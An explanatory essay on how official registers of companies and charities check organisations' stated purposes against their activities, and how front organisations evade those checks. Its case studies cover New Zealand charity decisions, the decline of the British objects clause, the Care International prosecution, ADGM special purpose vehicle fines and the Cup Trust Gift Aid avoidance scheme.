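# How registering organisations' stated purposes can verify what they do, and how front organisations evade it

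## What it means to register an organisation's purposes

Registering an organisation means entering its details on an official list. Most countries keep such lists for companies and charities, and many keep them for clubs, societies and religious bodies. To register, an organisation usually has to state who runs it, what rules govern it and what it exists to do. Its rules are called its constitution, whether they are a company's articles of association, a trust deed or the rules of a society. The purposes stated in the constitution are called the organisation's objects. The registrar is the official or agency that accepts, refuses, corrects or cancels entries.

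Applicants write their own statements of purpose, so an organisation with something to hide can copy the wording of an honest one. How much registrars can learn from a statement depends on what else they look at and what happens if the statement is false.

### What an applicant files and what it receives

A typical application contains the organisation's name, its constitution, including its objects (stated purposes), and the names of its officers (directors, trustees or committee members). Companies in many countries must also name their beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company, even if someone else is the owner on paper. Company law has largely stopped requiring objects, but charitable status still depends on them.

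In return the organisation may get legal personality, tax relief or permission to operate, depending on the register. New Zealand grants legal personality and tax relief separately. The guide *Charitable Structures* explains that an organisation there first takes a legal form and only then applies for charity status. An incorporated society, which needs at least ten members, is a legal entity separate from them. A basic charitable trust has no legal identity apart from its trustees, but it can still register as a charity. Charity status brings tax advantages, including for donors. According to *How do I register my organisation*, another guide for New Zealand non-profits, a charity that mentions donations in its application goes automatically onto the tax department's list of bodies whose donors can claim tax credits. Some societies laws make it an offence to operate without registering.

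The High Court of New Zealand explained in *Greenpeace of New Zealand Inc v Charities Registration Board* (2020) that the chief executive of the Department of Internal Affairs first considers a charity's application, and must take into account what the applicant does and proposes to do as well as its rules. The chief executive then advises the independent Charities Registration Board, which decides whether to register the applicant. The public register holds the organisation's rules, its application and all its annual returns. The Board can remove a charity that no longer qualifies or has engaged in serious wrongdoing, but must hear from it first. An aggrieved party can appeal to the High Court.

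Charities Services, the department's charities unit, makes most decisions to register or remove charities under delegated authority and leaves novel or complex cases to the Board. It reported in *Decision making by the Charities Registration Board* (2025) that 1,288 organisations joined the register and 890 left it in the 2024–25 financial year. Most of the 890 left voluntarily or had persistently failed to file annual returns, so few were removed because someone had compared their conduct with their objects.

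### Four questions

People consult a register to find out who an organisation is, what its stated purpose is, whether its known activities match that purpose, and whether anything is undeclared. These four questions are easy to confuse.

An organisation's stated purposes are easy to establish, because the registrar only needs to read its constitution. Identity documents and other official records can establish who the named officers are. They are less useful for establishing who gives the orders, since a nominee can sign truthfully in his own name. Establishing who is in control takes ownership records, bank mandates or the testimony of insiders.

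To check whether an organisation's known activities match its objects, the registrar needs accounts, publications, contracts, visits or interviews, and someone with the time to compare them with the constitution. Even if they match, the organisation may have other activities, missing from the registrar's file, that do not fit its objects.

Completeness means that there are no undeclared bodies, sites or activities. Nuclear inspectors treat it separately from the accuracy of what a state has declared. No filing can establish completeness, because a filing lists only what its author chose to include. The evidence has to come from other sources, such as tax and customs data, bank transfers, searches, defectors and reporters. Even a thorough search that finds nothing doesn't prove that nothing is there.

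### The purposes test and the activities test

A purposes test is a check of whether the stated objects qualify under the law. An activities test is a check of whether what the organisation does fits those objects. New Zealand's Board combines them in three steps, which it takes from a 2016 High Court judgment by Justice Ellis. It asks

1. whether the stated purposes are capable of being charitable;
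2. whether the activities are consistent with, or supportive of, a charitable purpose;
3. if some activities are not charitable, whether they are merely ancillary to a charitable purpose.

Something is "ancillary" if it is subordinate or incidental and not a purpose in its own right. The 2016 case concerned two foundations that funded cryonics research, which the Board had refused to register. According to Charities Services' summary, *The Foundation for Anti-Aging Research*, the court ordered their registration on the ground that such research could add to human knowledge even if it never achieved its goal.

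The first step is not hard to pass. When the Self-Sovereignty Faith applied in 2020, its rules contained no identifiable purposes. Charities Services pointed this out, and the group sent a draft charter with four. In its *Registration Decision* (2021), the Charities Registration Board accepted that all four were capable of being charitable. It still declined the application because it concluded from the rest of the charter and the group's submissions that the main purpose was to advance a set of beliefs too loosely organised to count as a religion in charity law.

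The case of the Scoop Foundation for Public Interest Journalism illustrates all three steps. The purposes in its trust deed were to educate the public about journalism and to fund reporting that informs New Zealanders. At the first step, the Charities Registration Board found in its *Registration Decision* (2019) that these purposes were charitable because they advanced education. At the second step, the Board also accepted the investigative journalism as charitable. But the trust wholly owned a company, Scoop Publishing Limited, and had kept it in business with loans of $72,637 since 2015. The Board treated this support as a separate purpose and asked whether it was charitable. It considered the company's website too unstructured and too opinionated to be educational. The trust could have raised money for charity through a business, but it had to show that the business could make money.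 The company's reported 2017 profit of $38,331 included $17,927 in loans from the trust and $28,498 from crowdfunding. Without those two items, the company lost about $8,000. At the third step, the Board held that support on this scale was not ancillary, and it declined to register the trust.

The foundation failed because it had not supplied enough information, even after Charities Services gave it eight months of extensions at the end to send more. Nobody accused it of being a front for anything else. A purposes test alone would have let it through almost at once. The activities test revealed a real problem, but the process took nearly four years, from September 2015 to July 2019, for one small applicant.

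In *Attorney-General v Family First New Zealand* (2022), the Supreme Court of New Zealand held that anyone deciding whether to register or remove an organisation must consider both its objects and its activities. Until then, it was disputed whether a registrar could look beyond the constitution at all. Family First, a group that campaigns for marriage and the traditional family, had argued that its purposes should be read from its trust deed, and that its activities mattered only if the deed was unclear. A majority of the Court of Appeal agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision. It also rejected Justice Ellis's view that the Charities Act left the older, narrower rule in place.

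Activities are imperfect evidence of an organisation's purposes, because the same activity can serve quite different purposes and somebody has to choose which activities go into the file. In Family First's case, officials gathered much of the material from the group's own website, and the government's lawyers summarised it in a table that gave a full research report the same weight as a short opinion piece. The Supreme Court accepted that such counting could mislead, and used the table only for a general impression. Still, activities are the only evidence that can show when a stated purpose is covering for a different one, which the High Court in the Greenpeace case called a sham.

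### Fronts and bodies that resemble them

A front organisation is a body whose public name or purpose hides who controls it or what it does. The term is wider here than in financial regulation. *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018), by the intergovernmental anti-money-laundering body FATF and the Egmont Group of financial intelligence units, defines a front company as a fully functioning company that looks legitimate but disguises illicit financial activity. Charities, churches and research institutes can also be fronts, and what they hide need not be financial.

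A shell company, as defined in the same report, has no independent operations, significant assets, ongoing business or employees. Many shells are lawful, and one may exist only to hold a property or to keep two investors' affairs separate. A shell becomes a front when somebody uses its name to conceal an owner or a transaction from people entitled to know. Being a shell is therefore weak evidence that a company is a front, and any test for shells would miss a front with staff, customers and tidy accounts.

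Purposes can also drift. Te Whānau o Waipareira Trust, New Zealand's largest integrated non-governmental provider of social services, has been a registered charity since 2008, with purposes that include health, welfare and education. It does that work with some 200 full-time staff. In September 2024 the Board gave it preliminary notice of deregistration over its structure and governance. The trust then reversed non-charitable loans and bonus payments, and set up a separate legal entity for its non-charitable activity. In December 2025 the Board let it stay on the register, subject to monitoring, as Charities Services' notice *Te Whānau o Waipareira Trust* (2025) records. The Department of Internal Affairs, in *Te Whānau O Waipareira Trust overhauls governance structure following DIA investigation* (2025), described this as narrowly avoiding deregistration. Correction made sense because the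 trust did genuine charitable work, which a front organisation may not do. The main source of public knowledge about the affair was outside the registrar's own file, and the University of Auckland's commentary *Charities no place for politics* (2025) gives most of the credit to one reporter, Matt Nippert of the *NZ Herald*.

A group that hides for fear of persecution is the hardest to distinguish from a criminal front. Suppose a banned congregation registers as a reading circle because its members would go to prison if they registered as a church. By the literal definition it is a front, and its registration papers would look just like those of a criminal one. It differs in its reason for hiding and in the harm its hidden activity does to others, but a registrar in a state that persecutes is the wrong person to judge either. A congregation that meets in secret and files nothing is not a front,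 because it doesn't pretend to be something else.

### An invented example

An example with invented numbers shows how far each test can go. Suppose 1,000 organisations apply, of which 10 are fronts. A check of documents rejects an average of 2% of the honest applicants, who make mistakes in their forms, and 5% of the fronts, whose organisers fill theirs in carefully. A check of activities on those that passed then flags an average of 60% of the remaining fronts and 5% of the remaining honest organisations.

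| | Honest | Fronts | Fronts as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 990 | 10 | 1% |
| Passed the document check | 970.2 | 9.5 | 0.97% |
| Flagged by the activity check | 48.5 | 5.7 | about 11% |
| Not flagged | 921.7 | 3.8 | 0.41% |

The document check barely reduces the share of fronts, because fronts pass it nearly as often as honest organisations do. The activity check is far better, since fronts are twelve times as likely as honest organisations to be flagged. Yet roughly nine in ten flags fall on honest organisations, because there are so many more of them. If the registrar refused everyone with a flag, it would turn away about 49 honest organisations to keep out fewer than six fronts. The ratio worsens quickly as fronts get rarer. If only one applicant in 1,000 were a front, and the checks stayed the same, about 1% of flags would fall on fronts.

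So a flag is a reason to ask questions. Flagging has cut some 980 files to 54, few enough for somebody to telephone the applicants, request bank statements or visit them. The Australian Charities and Not-for-profits Commission (ACNC) describes an applicant that wanted to promote culture but had also listed community sports events among its objects. Promoting sport is not a recognised charitable purpose in Australia, so an automatic rule would have refused the application. The commission asked what the events were for, and registered the applicant after it explained that it would take part in sports events that other charities ran to raise money for hospitals and medical research.

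In practice, nobody knows the true share of fronts, because every count misses the undetected ones. The 60% would probably change too, as organisers learn which activities draw attention. In the example, 3.8 fronts pass both checks unflagged.

### What a false statement gives the state

A front organisation that succeeds in registering still leaves a signed and dated statement of its purposes. The prosecution over Care International, a Boston charity unconnected with the large relief agency of that name, shows how useful such a statement can be. The facts below come from the 2011 decision of the United States Court of Appeals for the First Circuit in *United States of America v. Muhamed Mubayyid and Emadeddin Z. Muntasser*, which recounted the trial evidence in the light most favourable to the jury's verdict.

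Emadeddin Muntasser ran the Boston branch of the Al-Kifah Refugee Center, which supported mujahideen (Islamic fighters) in Afghanistan. Early in 1993, days after press reports linked Al-Kifah's Brooklyn branch to militants, he dissolved the Boston branch and incorporated a new organisation called Care. Its articles of incorporation listed charitable, religious, educational and scientific purposes. About six weeks later, he applied to the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for tax exemption. He described aid to disaster victims, orphans and refugees, but left out a newsletter that urged readers to join or finance jihad. He also denied that Care succeeded any other organisation. The IRS approved the application without asking for more information. The official who approved it testified that he would have requested the newsletter if he had known about it. Care's officers collected about $1.7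 million under the exemption between 1993 and 2003, according to the US Department of Justice.

The form did nothing to stop Care, but it was more useful as evidence. Care's articles named Muntasser as president and five other officers and board members, all of whom had held the same positions at Al-Kifah. The application recorded what Muntasser had told the government and when. By then, Care had already published at least two issues of the newsletter under its own name. Three successive officers, Muntasser, Samir Al-Monla and Muhamed Mubayyid, repeated this account in later annual returns, listing the same four relief programmes and answering "No" when asked about activities not previously reported. Prosecutors had no direct evidence that the three had agreed on anything, but the First Circuit held that the consistency of the misstatements over nearly ten years, always omitting what most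 endangered the exemption, was strong circumstantial evidence of a tacit agreement.

*Convictions Affirmed (and Reinstated) in "Care International" Prosecution* (Chesney, 2011) summarises the government's allegation that Care was at least partly a front for raising money for jihad. The offences the government had to prove were narrower: false tax returns, false statements, concealment, obstruction of the tax laws and a conspiracy to defraud the IRS. None of them required prosecutors to trace a payment to a fighter. But prosecutors still had to show what Care was really doing, and the trial lasted 24 days, so these offences were only relatively easy to prove. The jury convicted on most counts in 2008. The trial judge set several of those verdicts aside, and in 2011 the appeal court restored the conspiracy verdict against all three men and upheld the remaining convictions of Muntasser and Mubayyid.

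A false statement can also become too old to prosecute. The trial judge acquitted Muntasser and Al-Monla of obstructing the tax laws because their filings fell outside the limitation period. Mubayyid had filed amended returns between 2000 and 2002, which was recent enough to fall within it, and his convictions for false returns are based on those. If a register requires a newly signed statement every year, an organisation that keeps lying can still be prosecuted after the limitation period for its first declaration has ended.

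The Charity & Security Network, an American group that follows the effect of security laws on non-profits, has objected that the case raises questions about free speech and about how much detail a charity must give the tax authority. Mubayyid argued on appeal that the question about unreported activities was fundamentally ambiguous. The court upheld his convictions, but vague forms do leave honest charities unsure what to report and give dishonest ones an excuse for omissions. Muntasser's dealings with the FBI show why the wording of a question matters. In 1999 he told agents about a trip to Pakistan but didn't mention going on to Afghanistan, which was no offence because nobody had asked. In 2003 an agent asked him directly whether he had ever been to Afghanistan. He said no, and the jury convicted him of making a false statement.

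## The British companies register and the decline of the objects clause

For more than a century, a British company could do only what its objects allowed, and anything else it did was *ultra vires* (Latin for "beyond the powers") and void. British law has since abandoned that rule in stages, and most new companies now register without stating any objects. Recent reforms have focused on who runs a company.

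### The carriage maker and the Belgian railway

The leading case is *Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Co v Riche* (1875). Ashbury's memorandum of association, then a central part of any company's constitution, listed its objects as making and selling railway carriages, wagons and other railway plant, and carrying on business as mechanical engineers and general contractors. The company's directors agreed to finance the building of a railway in Belgium, with Riche as the contractor. The company later repudiated the agreement, and when Riche sued, it argued that it had never had the power to make the contract.

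The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, agreed with the company. It held that making railway equipment did not include building a railway, and it read "general contractors" as covering only the sort of contract that mechanical engineers make. The contract was therefore void from the start. Even the shareholders' unanimous consent could not make it valid, because shareholders had no more power than the directors to go outside the registered objects.

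*From Ultra Vires to Agency* (*Malaya Law Review*, 1986) explains that the Lords treated a registered company as created by statute with limited powers, unlike the older common-law corporations, which had full powers. The usual justification was that the limits protected investors and creditors, so that someone who had put money into a carriage works would not discover that the directors had spent it on a foreign railway.

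Courts also treated anybody who dealt with a company as having read its registered objects. A bank or supplier therefore had good reason to look them up and compare them with the proposed deal. This was a kind of activities test, with trading partners doing the checking and bearing the loss if they got it wrong. But it was applied mainly in lawsuits, often for the benefit of a party trying to escape a bargain. Riche, for example, lost his contract even though he had hidden nothing.

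### Thirty objects in one clause

Drafters responded by listing every business a company might conceivably enter. The House of Lords considered one such list in *Cotman v Brougham* (1918). Essequibo Rubber and Tobacco Estates, formed in 1910, had agreed to sub-underwrite 20,000 shares in an oil company, which meant taking shares that other investors did not buy. It received 17,200 of them and passed them on. Both companies later went into liquidation, and the oil company's liquidator listed the rubber company among those who might have to pay what was still owing on the shares. The rubber company's liquidator objected that underwriting oil shares was beyond the rubber company's powers.

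The objects clause had thirty sub-clauses, according to the summary in Casemine's *Cotman v. Brougham*. One covered promoting and financing other companies and dealing in their securities. A concluding sentence provided that no sub-clause should limit any other, so a court could not treat rubber as the main object and the rest as subordinate. The Lords held that the underwriting fell within the objects.

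The liquidator had also argued that such a broad list did not "state the objects of the company", as the law required. That argument failed because the statute made the registrar's certificate of incorporation conclusive evidence that a company had met the requirements for registration. Once the registrar had registered a company with an uninformative clause, a court hearing a dispute of this kind had to accept the clause.

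Two of the judges, Lord Finlay and Lord Wrenbury, complained that such drafting defeated the purpose of the objects clause, which was to tell shareholders and outsiders what a company did. They suggested that Parliament might reform the law. Parliament eventually made vague clauses easier to write when it amended the Companies Act 1985 to let a company state only that its object was to carry on business as a general commercial company.

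### Unrestricted objects

By then the clause gave readers very little information. *Remember the memorandum* (2017), by the law firm Reed Smith, points out that however widely the clause was drafted, there was still room for debate about what the company could do. Section 31 of the Companies Act 2006, headed *Statement of company's objects*, therefore made a company's objects unrestricted unless its articles specifically restrict them. The *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* (2006) trace this change to a recommendation of the Company Law Review, an earlier official study.

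The rule has applied to new companies since October 2009. Their memorandum is now a very short document in which the founders state that they wish to form a company and agree to become its members, as the Charity Commission's *The Companies Act 2006* describes. The law treats older companies' objects clauses as part of their articles, and these clauses continue to bind the directors until the company changes them and notifies the registrar. But a company can no longer use such a restriction to escape a contract with an outsider by claiming that it lacked capacity. Company Law Club's *What are a company's objects?* lists charitable companies and community interest companies among those that must still specify objects.

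The case for the change is strong. Honest firms change their business, and a carriage maker whose market is shrinking should be free to make buses even if its founders did not provide for them. Trading partners also need to know that a contract will bind. Under the old rule, a supplier risked losing its whole claim if it misread its customer's constitution.

Britain gave up a text against which to compare a company's conduct. An ordinary company no longer has a formal statement of purpose, so nobody can check whether its activities match. A later section describes an American company with a realtor's name that bought AI chips. In Britain it would have breached no objects clause, because it would not have needed one. Still, the 2006 Act probably weakened verification less than this suggests. A company could already list every purpose in 1918, and one that did was almost impossible to catch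 acting outside its objects, because neither a purposes test nor an activities test can reveal much when the clause permits everything.

### What a company declares now

A new company still describes its business to Companies House, the agency that keeps the register, by choosing one or more codes from a standard list of industries. It can update them in its confirmation statement, the annual filing in which it confirms that its details are correct. The codes are the nearest thing left to a statement of purpose, but they do not limit what the company may do, so a mismatch between the codes and the company's actual business is at most a reason to ask questions.

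The company must also name its people with significant control (PSCs). These are usually people who hold more than a quarter of its shares or votes, or who control it in some other way. This requirement is Britain's main way of recording beneficial owners, the people behind a company.

The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 reintroduced a minimal statement of purpose. Since March 2024, founders have had to state that they are forming the company for lawful purposes, and each confirmation statement must include a statement that the company's intended future activities are lawful. Forming a company for an unlawful purpose was already illegal. Money launderers and legitimate businesses make the same statements, so the registrar learns nothing from them about what a company does.

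The statement might help a prosecutor later, as the tax forms did in the Care International case, but it is much less specific than those forms, which required answers to particular questions. To prove that a company's purpose was unlawful, prosecutors would generally have to prove the unlawful scheme itself, and the statement would then add little to their case.

The Act's new powers for the registrar matter more. Companies House used to accept most documents that were complete and in the proper form. It can now query information, demand evidence, reject filings that conflict with its records, annotate the register and remove false or misleading material. It can also move a company's registered office to a default address if the company had no right to use the one it gave. A power to reject documents from disqualified directors was due no earlier than the end of 2026, according to Mondaq's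 *Company Law* (2026).

These powers could in principle help establish whether a company's activities match its description. So far, Companies House has used them mostly on addresses. Queries and removals affected 100,400 entities between March 2024 and March 2025, according to Plenitude Consulting's *UK ECCTA 2023* (2025). National Law Review's *Cleaning House* gives the removals in the agency's next annual report, of June 2026:

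| Removed from the register | Number |
|---|---|
| Misused registered office addresses | 151,000 |
| Officers' addresses | 119,000 |
| PSCs' addresses | 95,200 |
| Documents | 22,900 |

That is about sixteen addresses for every document. Wrong addresses are comparatively easy to identify, since the real occupier can complain and a computer can count how many companies share one flat. False accounts take more work to identify. The same report describes five companies that filed false accounts, some of them forged, claiming turnovers of up to £642 million when they had no genuine business. The High Court shut them down after an investigation by the Insolvency Service, the government agency that investigates company misconduct.

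ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026) reports that Companies House recorded over 138,000 actions against abuse between April and October 2026, affecting 73,000 corporate bodies. Better detection also prevented more than 4,200 suspicious filings, including over 2,700 attempts to form companies. These totals roughly show how busy the registrar has become, but they don't measure how much of the register is still false.

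### Identity verification

Since 18 November 2025, people have had to prove their identity to Companies House before becoming directors of a British company. They can do so through the government's online login or through an authorised agent, such as an accountant. People with significant control (PSCs) of a new company have 14 days after its incorporation to verify their identity. Existing directors had until their company's next confirmation statement, due between 18 November 2025 and 17 November 2026. Companies House estimated that six to seven million people would need to verify.

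Many directors and PSCs were late to verify their identity. *Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026) cites official figures showing that only 55% of directors and 42% of PSCs had confirmed a verified identity by the end of June 2026. By 11 November, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements linked to their confirmation statement, and another 11.4% were on what Companies House calls a pathway to compliance or enforcement. Companies House had verified 12.18 million appointments by then, or 82.94% of those on the register, leaving about 2.5 million unverified. Appointments outnumber people because one person can hold several (Market Business News, *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*, 2026).

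The penalties have been small so far. The agency sent 983,000 letters about non-compliance from November 2025 to May 2026, according to figures that the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption obtained for *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026). On 16 September 2026, in the first convictions for the new identity offences, a magistrates' court fined three directors £80, £166 and £307, plus costs, according to Mondaq's *UK Companies House Warns Directors To Verify Identities After First Prosecutions* (2026). One of them had verified his own identity but had let an unverified colleague keep acting as a director. Such fines would not deter anyone using a company to move large sums. A stronger deterrent is probably the rule that a company cannot file its confirmation statement until all its directors have verified their identities.

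Identity verification has improved the register's accuracy. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports over 75,000 corrections to personal data and 14,000 inaccurate addresses found for people with significant control (PSCs). Verification also makes it easier to link several directorships to one person, one of the aims quoted in Today's Family Lawyer's *Companies House ID changes now in force*. These links may lead investigators to related companies that a suspect has not mentioned, but only if those companies are on the register and use the same names.

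The check establishes that a named director is a real person, but a nominee can pass it. Companies House has also postponed checks on people who file documents on companies' behalf, to November 2027 at the earliest. Verifying identities is less useful if strangers can alter a company's entry. In March 2026, Companies House had to deal with a software flaw, introduced the previous October, that let users view and change other companies' details (City AM, *Companies House disciplined over 100 staff for compliance breaches*, 2026).

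### An undeclared controller

UK Sinosia Business Limited and Longshine Overseas Limited sold foreign clients the appearance of a British business by forming companies for them, supplying registered addresses and acting as company secretaries. The trade is lawful, but anyone in it must register with the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), and carry out anti-money-laundering checks. According to the Insolvency Service, HMRC had not approved Sinosia's application and Longshine had never registered. The High Court in London wound both companies up on 2 June 2026.

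Mondaq's *UK Insolvency Service Continues Crackdown On Firms Exploiting Companies House Register* reports that investigators found Sinosia had provided a registered office to at least 2,597 companies, and Longshine was secretary to another 1,746. The two had used a single London apartment as the registered office of 2,873 companies. Longshine itself appeared to be using a Fleet Street address without the landlord's knowledge. The client companies, mostly run from China, had registered as trading in anything from wholesale alcohol to computer equipment.

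Investigators also concluded that one man had controlled both companies until November 2024, although neither had disclosed him on the register. He denied all knowledge of them, but property records showed that he owned the lease on an address they used, and he had signed a rental agreement with Sinosia. Clients' fees went to personal or third-party bank accounts in China. The listed director admitted that the two companies were essentially one.

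Anyone who sorts the register by address can see thousands of companies at one apartment, and Companies House referred the case to the Insolvency Service. Finding the controller required a lease, bank details and an interview. If identity verification had been in force when the companies were formed, the listed director could have passed it and the man who controlled the companies could have stayed off the form. The new check tests the names a company supplies, so it does little to ensure that the company has named everyone it should.

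### Abu Dhabi's undertakings

Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), a financial centre in the United Arab Emirates with its own commercial law and registrar, still restricts some companies to the activities they declare. It licenses special purpose vehicles for a narrow set of functions, such as holding investments in property, and requires their founders to promise that the companies will do nothing else. ADGM's *Final Notice issued under section 50 of the Commercial Licensing Regulations 2015* (2023) concerns the owner of two such companies, HSQ Holdings and PL1 Holdings.

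Mohammed Wasim Nazir, their director and ultimate owner, acknowledged in writing that each would be a passive entity and conduct no commercial business. He also undertook to keep both within their licensed activities and to convert them into operating companies if the business required it. The arrangement therefore let an honest firm change its plans if it asked first.

HSQ and PL1 both joined the register on 11 June 2019. On 8 July, a website for investors announced them as the managers of two apartment developments in Dubai. Under the scheme, the manager let the apartments, paid the owners 60% of the net operating profit and kept the rest. The two companies handed the daily work to another of Nazir's businesses for 15% of the gross rent, and Nazir signed those agreements for both sides.

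The annual accounts showed none of this. The two companies filed nearly identical figures for 2019 and 2020, each showing fixed assets of $50,000 and no profits from the scheme. The breach was discovered because Nazir tried to close the companies. In June 2021 he applied to have them struck off and declared that they had no liabilities. ADGM published the applications, and 77 people objected to HSQ's and 25 to PL1's. The objectors reported unpaid returns and continuing lawsuits.

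Investigators took evidence from twelve of them, including income statements and letters that carried the companies' names and ADGM details. When they asked Nazir for a list of business activities, he referred them to the licence, which described each company as an SPV, and said there had been no commercial business. He was using the registered purpose as evidence of what the companies had done. Because that purpose was so narrow, a single income statement from an apartment manager was enough to contradict him. If the companies had been British, with unrestricted objects, managing apartments would not have been a breach, and the registrar could have asked only about an out-of-date industry code.

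The penalties were mainly for what Nazir told the registrar or kept from it. This notice fined him $20,000 for concealing documents from the investigators. ADGM's separate *Final Notice* (2023), issued under its companies regulations, fined him $45,000 for each of the two declarations about liabilities, which he had made without reasonable grounds. The penalties totalled $144,000, of which Nazir owed $114,000 and each company $15,000, and the breaches included exceeding the SPV licence (ADGM, 2023). Nazir did not respond to the warning notice or refer the concealment decision to the ADGM Courts, so no court tested the regulator's finding of concealment.

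ADGM has since enforced the same rule with fines of very different sizes. It fined Aquarius Global, a holding company that had strayed into operational work, only $8,000, after the company cooperated and put its licence in order. Aletihad's *ADGM's RA imposes fines of $3.6 million on Special Purpose Vehicle* (2025) reports that in April 2025 ADGM announced fines of $3.6 million in the case of AC Holding, a special purpose vehicle that had presented itself as an investment company and exchanged cryptocurrency for ordinary money. AC Holding had also filed four sets of false annual accounts.

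## Charity registers in Britain and the United States

Charities, unlike most companies, must still state their objects, but they can do so very broadly. The Cup Trust, an English charity founded in 2009, stated that it would spend its income on "all and any charitable purposes", which was about as uninformative as the rubber company's thirty sub-clauses in *Cotman v Brougham*. The trust recorded some £176 million in donations in 2010. By the end of March 2013 it had given £152,292 to charitable causes, according to *The Cup Trust* (2013), a report by the National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending for Parliament.

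### Eight days to register

The founder, Matthew Jenner, was a tax adviser who co-owned a company that marketed avoidance schemes. The Charity Commission's *The Cup Trust inquiry results (formerly a registered charity)* (2019) records that he set up the trust on 10 March 2009 with a single trustee, Mountstar (PTC) Limited. Mountstar was a British Virgin Islands company that operated from Jersey, and Jenner was one of its directors. The application described a grant-making charity that would generally support small or new charities for children and young adults.

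The Cup Trust applied on 30 March to the Charity Commission, which registers charities in England and Wales. The Commission put the application through its fast track, meant for applications that used standard documents and seemed low-risk, and registered the trust on 7 April. The application named a company in a known tax haven as the sole trustee, and the Commission later admitted to a parliamentary committee that this should have been a "red flag". The National Audit Office also found that the Commission had not adequately checked whether the trust fell within the jurisdiction of the High Court, which the law requires of every charity.

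More questions might not have changed the result. The Commission must register an applicant whose purposes are exclusively charitable and for the public benefit, if it also meets the jurisdiction and income conditions. Officials may ask how the applicant plans to carry out its purposes, but they cannot refuse registration on the suspicion that it will do something else. English law therefore tested only purposes, whereas New Zealand's three-step test also examines activities. The trust might have passed even New Zealand's test in April 2009, because it had no activities yet to examine. Jenner told the inquiry that he did not think the trust "particularly did anything" before that December.

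### Donations that went in a circle

Gift Aid is a British tax relief on donations. The charity reclaims the basic-rate tax that the donor has paid, and a donor who pays tax at a higher rate can claim a further sum. The Cup Trust's scheme aimed to produce both claims with hardly any giving. The National Audit Office illustrates it with a round of £100,000:

1. The trust borrows £100,000 and buys gilts (British government bonds).
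2. It sells the gilts to an intermediary for £10. The intermediary then has 48 hours to find somebody who will pay the trust £100,000. Otherwise the gilts come back.
3. The intermediary sells the gilts for £500 to a taxpayer who has agreed to make that payment.
4. The taxpayer sells the gilts for £100,000 and gives the trust £100,100. The trust repays its loan.
5. The trust claims £28,028 in Gift Aid, and the taxpayer claims £25,025 in tax relief.

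The taxpayer has spent £600 to claim more than forty times as much. The trust is £110 better off before any tax relief. In practice, all the steps took place on the same day, and one company, Romangate, held legal title to the gilts throughout, so neither gilts nor money moved.

The trust ran ten rounds of the scheme between January and November 2010, with more than 360 taxpayers. It claimed £46 million from HMRC, the tax authority, and the taxpayers stood to gain up to £55 million more. The trust kept £155,000 in cash. HMRC never paid the trust's claims.

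The letter that proposed the scheme to Mountstar said that the funds raised for charity would outweigh any risk to the trust's reputation. If HMRC had paid, the trust would have had tens of millions of pounds to give away, even after several million in fees. But almost all of that money would have come from the Treasury, and the "donors" would have made a profit.

The trust's accounts for the year to March 2010 were plainly odd, showing income of £97.6 million, costs of £97.5 million and no grants. But an annual return is a slow way to catch a scheme that needs only a day for each round. These first accounts were not due until 31 January 2011, two months after the last round, and the trust filed them late.

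### Why the trust stayed on the register

HMRC alerted the Commission about the trust in March 2010, and the Commission opened an investigation that month. It spent ten months gathering evidence and then asked a barrister for advice. By April 2011 it had narrowed its choices to removing the trust from the register or letting HMRC deal with the tax claims. In June it put its concerns to the trust, whose lawyers denied that tax avoidance was one of its purposes. The Commission decided in August that it lacked the evidence to remove the trust, and it closed the case in March 2012 with some advice to the trustee. It published nothing, reasoning that the trust was relatively unknown.

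The Commission distinguished between a charity's purposes, its founder's motives and its activities. Trustees who use a charity for something outside its purposes commit a breach of trust and may have to make good the loss, but the organisation remains a charity. The courts may consider motives and activities when the written purposes are unclear. The Cup Trust's purposes were, in the Commission's word, "unequivocal", so its conduct could not be used to interpret them, and the broadest possible statement of purpose therefore gave the trust the most protection.

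As an exception, the Commission may remove a charity as a sham if later evidence shows that its founders set it up to carry out non-charitable activity. It remained disputed whether the Cup Trust was a sham. Parliament's Committee of Public Accounts concluded that it had never met the criteria for registration. The National Audit Office thought the Commission's decision not to remove it was reasonable on the evidence available, and a tribunal accepted in 2013 that it was a charity. The trustee had told the first investigation that the idea for the scheme emerged in September 2009, after registration. But in 2015 Anthony Mehigan, another of Mountstar's directors, stated in court proceedings that the charity "was established as part of a tax avoidance scheme". The Commission quoted him in its 2019 report but still held that the trust had been properly registrable on what was known at the time.

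### A £300 fine and a new power

*The Times* and the *Mirror* reported the scheme on 31 January 2013, and the committee questioned the Commission and HMRC in March. The Commission was able to act because of a smaller matter, the trust's failure to respond to HMRC's formal requests for information about its tax claims. On 10 April HMRC told the Commission that the trust had ignored these requests and had incurred a £300 fine, then daily penalties totalling £3,420. The Commission treated this as evidence of mismanagement, which is a ground for a statutory inquiry even if nobody can prove what a charity is really for. It opened an inquiry on 12 April and gave control of the trust to an interim manager two weeks later.

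Mountstar appealed and lost. Civil Society's *Tribunal upholds recent Charity Commission actions against Cup Trust* (2013) reported that the tribunal found the Commission's earlier decisions not to act "difficult to understand". The inquiry had legal powers to demand answers, and it found facts that the registration papers had omitted. Jenner had received more than £2 million in fees from the taxpayers. He had resigned as a director of Mountstar while it decided to join the scheme, which made him look uninvolved on paper. The trust's professional "fundraiser", Harry Associates, did no fundraising. The inquiry called it a shell, created to receive fees so that nobody would see them going directly to Jenner's partnership. These are a regulator's findings, not criminal convictions, and the participants had a senior barrister's opinion that the scheme was lawful.

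The interim managers withdrew the tax claims in 2016, with the High Court's approval. They wound up the trust and gave its last £11,529.84 to a children's hospice charity, so it left the register in May 2017 without any ruling that it had failed the purposes test.

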